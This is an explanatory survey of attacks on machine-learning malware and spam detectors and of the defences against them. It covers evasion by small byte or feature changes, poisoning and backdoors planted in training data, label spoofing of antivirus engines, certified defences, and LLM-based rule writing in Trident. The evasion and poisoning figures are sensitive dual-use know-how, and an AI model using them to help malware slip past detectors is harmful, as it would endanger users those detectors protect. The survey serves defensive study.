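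Against Gmail, the mathematical attack was also the easy one. Gmail uses a small neural network, Magika, to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues used gradients to find changes that made Magika misjudge a file's type, which could send a malicious document to a scanner for another file type. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. The attacker had full knowledge of the model because Google had published the same one that Gmail was using.

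The 90% success rate is against Magika alone, but the researchers also worked with Gmail staff to build malware samples that got past the whole system. They did not have to fool the specialised scanners, which would have been much harder. Google has since deployed a more robust version of Magika in Gmail.

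## Defences against evasion and what they guarantee

Some defences make known attacks fail more often. Others come with a proof that no change of a certain kind can get a malicious item past the detector. The proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they use only that kind of change. Both usually make the detector somewhat worse at ordinary detection.

### Adversarial training

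In adversarial training, developers disguise malware themselves and train the detector on it with the correct label. Let θ be the model's weights and Δ(*x*) the set of altered versions of item *x* that an attacker could produce. The loss *L* measures how wrong a verdict is. The developers look for the θ that minimises

average over all training items (*x*, *y*) of [ max *L*(*f*(*x*′; θ), *y*) over all *x*′ in Δ(*x*) ]

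The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's best disguise for each item, and the chosen θ is the detector that does best against those disguises. In practice, developers attack the current detector, add the successful disguises to the training data, retrain and repeat.

This leaves two gaps. The set Δ contains only the changes the developers thought of. Also, no practical attack finds the best disguise in a large set, so the detector learns only from the disguises that one attack finds.

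McFadden and colleagues measured both gaps on seven Android detectors. They hardened each detector in 15 rounds, once with REPLICANT and once with their adaptation of Pierazzi and colleagues' older method, and then attacked it with full knowledge of the model.

| Attack used in training | Success of the older method | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older method | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

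Hardening a random forest with the older method reduced that method's success rate to 7.8%, but REPLICANT still succeeded 77.4% of the time. Testing only with the older method could therefore make the defence look much better than it was. The older method always picks the most promising change, so its disguises are more alike than REPLICANT's.

To test the other gap, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of their collection of harmless code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the same half, and 91.3% when it could use the whole collection.

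Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8. The drop varied a lot between detectors, with Sec-SVM losing 18 points and DeepDrebin losing none.

### Detectors that ignore harmless content

Most attacks in the evasion literature add harmless content to malware. In a monotonic detector, added content can never lower the score, so adding it does not help malware evade detection. If every feature of *x*′ is at least as large as the same feature of *x*, then *f*(*x*′) must be at least *f*(*x*). In a linear model such as DREBIN, this means no weight may be negative.

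The toy detector from the discussion of evasion gave 1.2 points for sending text messages, 0.6 for reading the phone's state and −1.5 for a calendar screen, and flagged any app that scored above 0. Changing the calendar screen's weight to 0 makes the detector monotonic.

| App | Original score | Monotonic score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware that sends text messages | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same malware with a calendar added | −0.3 | 1.2 |
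| Harmless calendar that sends reminders by text | −0.3 | 1.2 |

The calendar no longer helps the attacker. But the last two apps have identical features, so the detector has to flag both or neither, and it now raises a false alarm on the harmless one. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would prevent this false alarm, but the detector would then catch only malware that also reads the phone's state, which scores 1.8.

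An attacker can still lower the score by removing or hiding features. If the malware doesn't need the phone's state, removing the request for it brings the score back to 1.2. Encrypting the code that sends messages may hide that feature from a detector that doesn't run the app. Replacing a known function with an equivalent one that has no weight also lowers the score.

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs, and to a linear model that looks for six-byte sequences. The attacker knew everything about the models but could only append content.

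| Model | Evasion by appending | Accuracy without attack | Recall without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| Non-Negative MalConv | 0.6% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 0% | 91.1% | 88.5% |

Almost all of the loss in performance came from missed malware, while precision hardly changed. The loss was larger for spam. Adding seven ordinary words got every spam message in a 2006 collection past a standard filter. Non-negative weights stopped this attack completely, but accuracy without an attack fell from 96.5% to 82.6%. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tried softer limits on the weights to recover accuracy, but a model with any remaining negative weights no longer has the full guarantee.

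### Why Non-Negative MalConv failed

The 0.6% in the table should have been zero. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value. Because malware in the training data tended to be smaller than harmless software, the network had learned to count padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending anything to a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues proposed fixing this by giving padding no weight.

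Non-Negative MalConv was one of the three targets in the 2019 evasion contest. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, got all 50 malware files past all three detectors. Adding content from harmless programs worked against Non-Negative MalConv too, although its design should have prevented this. The contest's version missed the malware even though it flagged 87.7% of the 448 programs in a fresh copy of Windows. Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, cite three other studies that found the model vulnerable to appended content.

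Non-negative weights guarantee only that the score rises with the numbers they multiply. MalConv first converts each byte into eight learned numbers, and nothing ensures that adding bytes to a file can only raise those numbers. The guarantee protects against added bytes only if it covers every step from the file to the score.

### A guarantee that starts with the features

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) states this requirement precisely. If a model is monotonic in its features, and none of the changes an attacker can make to a program lowers any feature, then no sequence of those changes can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one, however large the total change.

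Many common features fail this test. If 30 of the 100 characters in a program's text are the letter *x*, the share of *x* is 30%. Adding 100 other characters lowers the share to 15%, while the count of *x* stays at 30. EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs, contains many such shares.

Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of imported functions. They ran eight automated attacks, with a minute for each, on 200 malware files the detector had caught. All the models in the table are gradient-boosted trees, the type LightGBM builds.

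| Features | Monotonic | Area under the ROC curve | Files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EMBER | No | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Yes | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | No | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Yes | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER without easily lowered features | No | 93.8% | 100% |

As the theory predicts, making the model monotonic didn't help with EMBER's features. With the 40 features it gave a real guarantee, but it made the model much worse at telling malware from harmless programs. The area under the ROC curve was 76.2%, which means that a random piece of malware scores higher than a random harmless program only about three times in four.

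The last row seems to show a much better trade-off, but no proof supports it. Gimenez and colleagues found the easily lowered features by studying 1,033 examples of disguised malware, so the result shows resistance to attacks like those. Even for the same attacks, no successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

They also propose ERDALT, a neural network that learns from such examples how to combine features when an attacker can lower one by raising another. If an attacker can replace the function `CreateFile` with `CreateFileEx`, they can lower the count of either function but not the sum of the two. ERDALT reached an area of 93.0%, and the attacks failed on 96.0% of files. Its robustness would be guaranteed only if the training examples included every change available to attackers, and if each change had the same effect on the features of every program.

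### Voting over altered copies

Certified smoothing covers removed and replaced content as well as added content, but only in small amounts. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) creates the copies by deleting bytes at random.

Suppose the detector deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, and 98% of the resulting copies are classified as malicious. An attacker then replaces 100 bytes. The chance that a copy has lost all 100 of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, and such a copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore change at most 39% of the votes, which leaves at least 59% for malicious. If the attacker replaces 150 bytes, up to 53% of the votes could change, so a malicious majority is no longer guaranteed.

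In general, if a share μ of the copies get the malicious verdict and *p* is the probability of deleting a byte, the guarantee covers up to

*r* = log(1.5 − μ) / log *p*

changed bytes, rounded down. Huang and colleagues prove the same limit for any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. Since the detector can only estimate μ from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

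With the deletion probability *p* at 99.5%, a unanimous vote guarantees the verdict against changes to at most 138 bytes. Extending the guarantee to 10,000 bytes would leave an average of about 69 bytes in each copy of a one-megabyte program, which is very little to base a verdict on. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, 91% of test files received a correct verdict guaranteed against 128 changed bytes. Each file required on the order of a thousand judgments.

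*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) points out that many attackers can change more than 128 bytes. In Fleshman and colleagues' attack, for example, the appended section could be a quarter of the file's size or more. The proof doesn't cover such attacks, though smoothing may still make them harder, and Huang and colleagues did see lower success rates for several of them.

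*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) takes a vote over 50 copies of a program's EMBER features instead of its bytes. Each copy loses 20% of the feature groups and has noise added to some of the rest. The certificate covers changes to the features, which are hard to translate into changes to the file because one block of appended text can shift many features at once. The deletion rate is also so low that an altered group remains in 80% of the copies, enough to overturn any majority in the worst case. The certificate therefore needs stronger assumptions than the counting argument above.

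### Hardening a detector that has to keep up with drift

A detector in use needs regular retraining, which can interfere with its defences. McFadden and colleagues updated their Android detectors with 400 labelled apps a month for three years. The table shows their average results over that period against an attacker who knew the model.

| Detector | F1 | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
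| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened at the start, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened at the start, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, disguised malware in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates partly undid the hardening. Including disguised malware in every update prevented this and barely lowered F1. But the attackers kept the strategy they had learned at the start, so their low success rates probably make the defence look stronger than it is.

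*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* studied the same problem on Windows. Its detector, AdvDA, converts programs to images. It learns from labelled programs from March to May 2024 and 500 from a more recent month, and is trained to represent old and new programs similarly so that what it learns from the old ones also applies to the new ones. The study compared nine configurations, including one without a defence, in five monthly rounds of updating and testing.

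One attack worked in feature space, slightly changing every pixel of the image. The other rewrote function calls in the program file without changing the program's behaviour, and it needed only the detector's score. Recall in the table is for unaltered malware, averaged over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Disguised examples in training | Success in feature space | Success with real files | Recall | Training time in hours |
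|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Images, recent data only | 28.6% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Images, old and recent data | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Files, recent data only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Files, old and recent data | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Protection against the feature-space attack depended on disguising the old data too. Against the attack on files, disguising the old data added only about two percentage points of protection, and recall fell by more than half. The detector then missed 69% of undisguised malware, so attackers would have little reason to disguise it.

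This is probably because small pixel changes work in much the same way on all programs, while changes to function calls are specific to each file. The disguised files also replaced the ordinary old malware in training instead of being added to it, which may explain much of the lost recall.

Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. In defending a real product, the attack on files matters more because it produces working malware. Recent data alone gave good protection against that attack, with almost no loss of recall. But the study attacked only malware that all nine configurations had caught, between 54 and 541 files per test. These are the clearest cases, so the attacks might succeed more often on other malware.

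### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Huang and colleagues recall that a leading machine learning conference accepted nine defences for its 2018 meeting, and that researchers broke six of them months before the meeting and another thirteen defences soon afterwards. Developers often test a new defence with old attacks, which may fail for reasons an attacker could easily get around.

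In Fleshman and colleagues' tests of ordinary MalConv, the attack failed on 4.6% of the files because MalConv's scores for them were so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1. This left the attack without a usable gradient. An attacker who noticed this could remove the final step that squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and run the same attack again, so the failures are not evidence of partial robustness.

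An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. When Sec-SVM's developers tested it against a fully informed attacker who could only add features, its detection rate fell from 95% to 60%, according to Fleshman and colleagues. Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded it with every app they managed to build. The two tests used different data, but the later result is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do.

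Tests also need to vary the strength of the attack. In the drift study, small attacks succeeded only 3.2% of the time against a model hardened with small pixel changes to both old and recent data, but attacks with changes four times as large succeeded 75.9% of the time.

A valid proof makes this search unnecessary for the changes it covers. Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the model, the defence and the source of its randomness. The program that implements a proof still needs testing, as MalConv's padding showed.

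### What several layers add

Microsoft has used monotonic models in its Defender antivirus since late 2018, following a proposal in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018). Microsoft reported that these models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both. At the time of that report, apparently 2019, it had three monotonic models in use, and one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had caught. Microsoft gave no figure for false alarms.

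A monotonic model ignores signs of legitimacy, such as a digital signature from a trusted authority. This helped against malware like the LockerGoga ransomware, which its developers had signed with a valid certificate. Microsoft also said that monotonic models were key to stopping attacks like the one on Cylance.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the whole product, because Microsoft feeds the results of all its models into another model that makes a combined judgment. Added content can still lower the ordinary models' scores, which could change the combined verdict. If Defender instead blocked a file whenever a monotonic model flagged it, added content could never reverse that decision.

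Other layers can use evidence that a file's contents don't provide. In addition to models on the device and in the cloud, Microsoft lists a sandbox, the reputation of files and web addresses, and rules written by experts. A program with encrypted code may look harmless to every model that only reads the file, but a sandbox may still catch it when it runs. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) also recommends adding methods that don't use machine learning, because defended models may still be open to evasion.

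These layers have drawbacks too, because they can respond slowly and their false alarms add up. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that protection against the Bad Rabbit ransomware took 14 minutes in a case where sandbox analysis played a part. That is fast for an investigation but slow for someone who has just opened the file. If any of three layers can block a file, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, the product may block up to 0.3% of them.

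Keeping some models in the cloud means that malware authors can't test new versions against them offline and have to do it where Microsoft can watch. This makes thousands of attempts risky, but the seven or so queries that REPLICANT needed per app would be much harder to notice.

How much harder a monotonic guarantee makes evasion depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues note that criminals who rent malware as a service may not have its source code. They can easily add content with ready-made tools, but added content does not help malware evade a properly built monotonic detector. The people who wrote the malware can also remove or rewrite the parts that give it away, and their main limit is the work a new version takes.

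## Poisoning: attacks on what the detector learns from

Attackers poison a detector by tampering with the data or labels it learns from. Unlike evasion, this changes the detector itself, which may then misjudge items that nobody has disguised.

Accidental label errors can also mislead a detector, but an attacker can choose where the errors fall. Putting ten wrong labels on near-copies of a single app may be enough to determine how the detector classifies that app. An attacker can also do damage with unusual items that are correctly labeled.

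Poisoning attacks have three main aims:

- Making the detector useless. If it makes enough mistakes, its users will switch it off.
- Changing the verdict on one chosen item. The attacker may want a particular piece of malware to pass, or want the detector to block a competitor's program.
- Planting a backdoor. The detector learns to treat a certain mark as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker later adds the mark to malware. Unmarked items get their usual verdicts, so ordinary tests don't expose the backdoor.

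An attacker's options also depend on who assigns the labels. A spammer who reports junk mail as "not spam" supplies the label directly. Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal supplies only the file, and antivirus engines label it. An attack that works even though the engines label the file correctly is a clean-label attack. The attacker may also trick the engines into mislabeling the file, which *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) calls label spoofing.

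### Training data from strangers

Security companies can't easily avoid training on data from strangers. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) estimate that a good malware detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover, because it includes custom programs and many versions of popular ones. Companies therefore take files from shared feeds that anyone can submit to. Mail filters are exposed more directly, since any spammer can email the people whose mail trains the filter.

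Drift makes this worse, because each retraining gives attackers another opportunity.

### How 20 messages change a spam filter

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns from word counts. It gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

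Suppose the training data contain 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. An attacker sends 20 messages full of ordinary business words, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. The table shows how the scores change if the attacker sends 20 messages and if the attacker sends 100.

| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Score before | After 20 | After 100 |
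|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| meeting | 20 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| turbine | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Thursday (not in the attack) | 20 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

"Meeting" and "turbine" start with the same score, but 20 messages are enough to make "turbine" look like spam because the filter has rarely seen it. A company that sells turbines would soon lose legitimate mail. The real filter also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which the table leaves out. SpamBayes then combines the scores of up to 150 words in a message, choosing those that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail. By default, a combined score above 0.9 means spam, 0.15 or less means legitimate, and anything in between is "unsure".

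Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this attack on SpamBayes in 2008, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker's messages would always be labeled as spam in training. They added 101 messages, each containing the 90,000 most common words from internet discussion groups, to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The filter then misjudged 36% of legitimate mail.

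The attacker controlled only 1% of the messages but a far larger share of the words. With twice as many attack messages, those messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have made the attack much harder.

A more focused attack needs fewer words. A company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing the names of the rival's products and staff. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and changed the filter's verdict on 60% of target messages by guessing 30% of the words in each. They tested only 20 targets, so the figure is rough.

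Attackers can also disrupt tools that group malware by behaviour. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack on one such tool, Malheur, in which 5% poisoned samples made it merge all 40 groups into one.

### Backdoors in malware detectors

Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor in a detector using only harmless programs. They marked the programs with a particular combination of feature values and kept their correct labels. A detector trained on enough of these programs learns to treat the mark as a sign that a program is harmless.

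The detector was a LightGBM model trained on 600,000 Windows programs, using EMBER's features. When 6,000 of the training programs (1%) carried a mark made of eight features, the detector caught less than 3% of the marked malware it had caught before the attack. Its accuracy on unmarked files changed by less than 0.1%.

That result assumes an attacker who knows the detector and can set any feature to any value found in harmless programs. When the researchers used the same share of poison but only the 17 features they could change in working programs, the detector still caught 56% of marked malware in the most effective attack. Adding the mark also broke some malware, and between 61% and 66% of the successfully marked samples kept their malicious behaviour in a sandbox, so attackers would have to discard or repair the rest.

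This backdoor protects malware by any author, which makes it easier to find. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for it with MNTD, which trains a classifier on thousands of models, some with random backdoors, to recognise the backdoored ones. The classifier separated backdoored models from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.919.

They then designed a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware family. Malware by the same author tends to share features, so they searched for a mark that works only in combination with those features. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data, about 100 Android apps, was enough. The table shows the share of marked malware that passed as harmless, for four of the ten families tested.

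| Protected family | Protected malware | Other malware |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plankton | 97.7% | 18.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |

The detector's F1 score on unmarked apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928 for all ten families, compared with 0.926 without poisoning. MNTD could not reliably find this backdoor, perhaps partly because the attack used less poison than the older one, which used 4%.

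In these experiments, the attacker had all the training data and the same type of model as the detector, and changed only the numbers representing each app. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, the success rate fell from 93% to 75% for the Leadbolt family but only from 98% to 95% for the Mobisec family. The attack remained effective when the researchers built the mark into the apps themselves, although it became slightly easier to detect.

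### Tricking the engines that assign labels

Antivirus engines often recognise malware by a short pattern of bytes, while a learned detector usually classifies a file by features of the whole file. An attacker can exploit this difference with a tiny change that reverses the engines' verdict but hardly affects those features.

Lan and colleagues took harmless Android apps and added small files that many antivirus engines recognise as malicious. An average of 20 engines flagged the altered apps. The files sat in a folder that DREBIN and two other feature extractors ignore, so detectors trained on the features of harmless apps labelled "malicious". Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered detectors' performance by 15% at low false-positive rates. Poisoning 0.015%, or about six apps in a dataset of 40,000, was enough to make a detector flag one chosen app.

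This attack depends on a folder the detector doesn't read. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement and also reversed the attack, so that malware was labelled harmless. They repeatedly changed parts of a Windows program and rescanned it to find which bytes an engine's verdict depended on. They then trained eight detectors on data labelled by 13 engines, counting a file as harmless only if all 13 passed it. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs.

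| Poisoned copies per target | Share of all training data | Targets misjudged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.22% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 92% |

The 100 copies for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. The detectors' average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 points.

On VirusTotal itself, the attack succeeded only in getting harmless programs labeled malicious. The average number of engines that flagged the altered harmless programs rose from 0 to 26, enough for a malicious label under the usual rules. For altered malware, the average fell from 52 to 29, which still means a malicious label. Getting harmless software mislabeled is therefore a practical threat, provided a victim collects the files, but getting malware labeled harmless would require evading many more engines.

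### Attacks on retraining

Active learning makes it easier for an attacker to get items into the training data because it selects unusual items for labeling. Suppose a company receives 10,000 apps a month and experts label the 400 strangest. An attacker who submits 100 very strange apps supplies 1% of that month's apps but up to 25% of the newly labeled ones. Even if the experts label them all correctly, the attacker can still carry out a clean-label attack, which only requires getting correctly labeled items into the training data.

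Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested such a backdoor on a neural network that retrains on the items a drift detector finds most unusual. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data. With 1,000 poisoned Windows programs and a strong mark, all marked malware got past the classifier, but the same mark also worked every time without poisoning, as plain evasion. Poisoning made a visible difference only for weaker marks, and raised the success rate of the weakest from 78% to 86%.

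The malware also had to avoid being among the 500 most unusual items, which analysts would inspect. More poison sometimes made this part of the attack less successful. CADE, one of the drift detectors, has to represent each item precisely enough to reconstruct it. When many poisoned programs crowded into the region for harmless software, CADE moved items with the mark further out, where they looked suspicious. This defence is accidental and depends on the type of drift detector.

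Active learning can also help a detector recover. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, reversed some of the labels in an Android detector's original training data and then updated the detector every month. It took nine months on average to come within 0.05 of the F1 score of a detector that had never been poisoned, and longer when more labels were reversed. That is a long time to run a damaged detector, and the training data in this experiment was poisoned only once.

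### Detectors that learn from their own predictions

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) reports that its self-labelling method for Windows malware matches leading methods that receive 300 correct labels for new samples. But even without an attacker, a detector that trains on its own predictions also learns its own mistakes, a problem *ADAPT* (2025) calls "self-poisoning".

An attacker's evasion becomes poisoning when the detector trains on its own labels. If disguised malware gets past the detector, the detector labels it harmless and trains on it, which makes the next disguised copy even more likely to pass. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the effect by the share of disguised samples that receive the wrong label. When that share is 0, training on the samples is adversarial training, which hardens the detector, and when it is 1, the same samples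 poison the detector as much as possible.

Both self-labelling methods try to limit bad labels. *LFreeDA* discards predictions that look unreliable, and *ADAPT* treats the two classes differently because drift affects malware more often than harmless software. Such filters work best when the detector is unsure about the labels it gets wrong. An attacker will try to make it confident in a wrong label, so at least some labels should come from a source that the same disguise can't fool.

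### Real incidents

Public reports of real poisoning attacks are rare. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is first-hand, but outsiders can't check it.

The evidence about antivirus feeds is more disputed. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had accused it of inserting malicious code into common harmless files and submitting them anonymously to VirusTotal. They said it wanted to make rivals' products flag the genuine files. Kaspersky denied this. A Microsoft research director told Reuters that he had traced a 2013 false alarm about printer software to a doctored file, but he did not identify who had made it.

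It is therefore fairly well established that somebody planted tampered samples, but the accusation against Kaspersky comes from two anonymous sources. The case is a precedent for label spoofing, though it isn't clear that any learned model was involved. A successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one.

### Which defences work

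Removing outliers is an effective defense against careless attackers. Severi and colleagues ran an isolation forest on the 32 most important features to find items that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows three versions of their attack on LightGBM, each using 6,000 poisoned files and a mark that working programs can carry.

| Values used in the mark | Marked malware caught | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Caught after removal |
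|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare | 59% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99% |
| Common, but weak evidence for either class | 56% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99% |
| Typical of harmless software | 83% | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |

The last attack blended in so well that the defence missed nearly all of it, but it let only 17% of marked malware through. In this test, an attacker had to choose between a strong attack and a hidden one. Later attacks improved on that trade-off. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried six defences against their attack with 13 engines, which reduced the share of misjudged targets only from 92% to between 82% and 87%.

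Another approach is to train the detector with and without each new item and reject items that make it worse. Nelson and colleagues found that this caught every message in the dictionary attack without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, which made the detector worse only on a target message that had not arrived yet. Testing every item this way would also take a lot of computation for a large malware detector.

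Limiting the training data taken from any one source can reduce the number of poisoned items. If the filter in the example with 1,000 spam messages counts only one message per sender, the 20 attack messages from one sender count as one, and the score of "turbine" rises to 0.18 instead of 0.70. An attacker can get around this by using 20 sender addresses, so the limit helps only if new identities are hard to obtain. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend a similar limit on near-identical files, along with records of each file's origin and extra checks on files whose labels change suddenly. Their attack relies on many slightly different copies, so these measures fit it well, but the team has not tested them.

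Certified defences exist for training data too. In deep partition aggregation, one of the six defences in that study, developers divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Each poisoned file can affect only one model. If all five models in a set of five agree, an attacker has to change three votes to change the verdict, so it is safe against any two poisoned files.

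The study used five models, and the attack still succeeded against 86% of targets. The proof is valid, but with five models it covers at most two poisoned files. A guarantee against 100 poisoned files needs at least 201 models in full agreement. With the study's roughly 169,000 training files, each model would learn from about 840. Covering the 6,000 poisoned files for all 60 targets would take 12,001 models with about 14 files each, too few to learn anything useful.

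### Fast updates and safe updates

The best time to find poisoned data is before training. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) significantly lowered a LightGBM detector's recall with small changes to the lists of functions that programs import. They call for checks before new files enter the training data. Checks such as rescanning a file after a few days, comparing it with similar files and running it in a sandbox take time, during which the detector misses new malware that it could have learned to recognise.

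Operators can reduce this conflict by adding files that their own analysts have examined to the next update and delaying anonymous submissions. But trusted collections tend to be small and unrepresentative. If an operator leaves out public submissions altogether, its detector will be trained on fewer examples of unusual harmless software and will probably raise more false alarms.

Testing each new model on a fixed, trusted set before release takes little effort and should catch attacks that make the detector generally worse. It won't catch a backdoor or an attack on one item, because these hardly change the overall scores. Adding a list of widely used programs that the detector must never flag would protect those programs, but not a small developer's software that isn't on the list. Keeping the previous model and a record of where every training file came from at least lets the company undo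 an attack once somebody notices it.

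## Detectors built on large language models

The detectors discussed so far learn from files, emails or traffic that a security team has collected. A large language model (LLM) is already trained, so the team can use a written instruction, called a prompt, to ask it whether an item is malicious.

Security products and analysts now use LLMs for several tasks. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such tools, reports that VirusTotal's Code Insight writes plain-language summaries of code and that Microsoft's Copilot in Defender analyses suspicious files. Analysts also use LLMs to explain decompiled code, which a tool reconstructs from a finished program. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups where the LLM works inside the analyst's own tools, sometimes with permission to run commands. LLMs are also used to judge emails or sort alerts by urgency.

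An LLM rarely reads a whole program, because the raw bytes usually don't fit in its context window. Another tool first extracts evidence for it, such as function names, text strings or a sandbox report of what the program did.

### Trident: an LLM that writes rules

Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, first asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify 500 malicious and 500 harmless Windows programs from their sandbox reports. It caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. If one file in a hundred were malicious, only about 10% of its alarms would be real.

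In one of the false alarms, Gemini treated a harmless program as suspicious because it had changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When asked to write a detection rule for this behavior, Gemini produced one that flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs. Changing proxy settings is unusual, but harmless programs do it much too often for it to be good evidence of malware. An LLM that judges one file at a time cannot measure how common a behavior is.

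Trident therefore uses the LLM mainly to write rules, which the researchers can test before using them:

1. Gemini read the reports of 4,307 malicious programs from the first month of data and wrote 13,998 rules.
2. The researchers discarded rules that didn't work properly or that flagged any of the 7,006 harmless programs. This left 8,648.
3. They grouped rules with similar names, since many described the same behaviour, and ended up with 2,396 groups.
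4. A new program counts as harmless if it matches no rule, malicious if it matches more than six groups, and uncertain otherwise.
5. A tree-based classifier gives a second verdict from EMBER's static features. Gemini reads the report only if the two verdicts differ, and the majority decides. In a tie, the classifier's score settles the matter.

The data came from BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs, with sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless programs. Every system in the table except the LLM used by itself was trained on the first month, September 2019, and the results are averages over the following 12 months.

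| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLM alone (1,000 programs) | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with the LLM deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

None of the rules flagged a harmless program in the first month, but together they flagged 1.6% of later harmless programs, because thousands of very small false-positive rates add up. Combining the rules with other evidence removed nearly all of these false alarms. If 1% of programs were malicious, about 97% of Trident's alarms would be real.

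The parts of Trident complement each other because they fail on different files. The rules mostly missed malware whose reports were nearly empty because it had detected the sandbox or crashed. The static classifier can still classify these files, but its F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's was 0.975 at both the start and the end.

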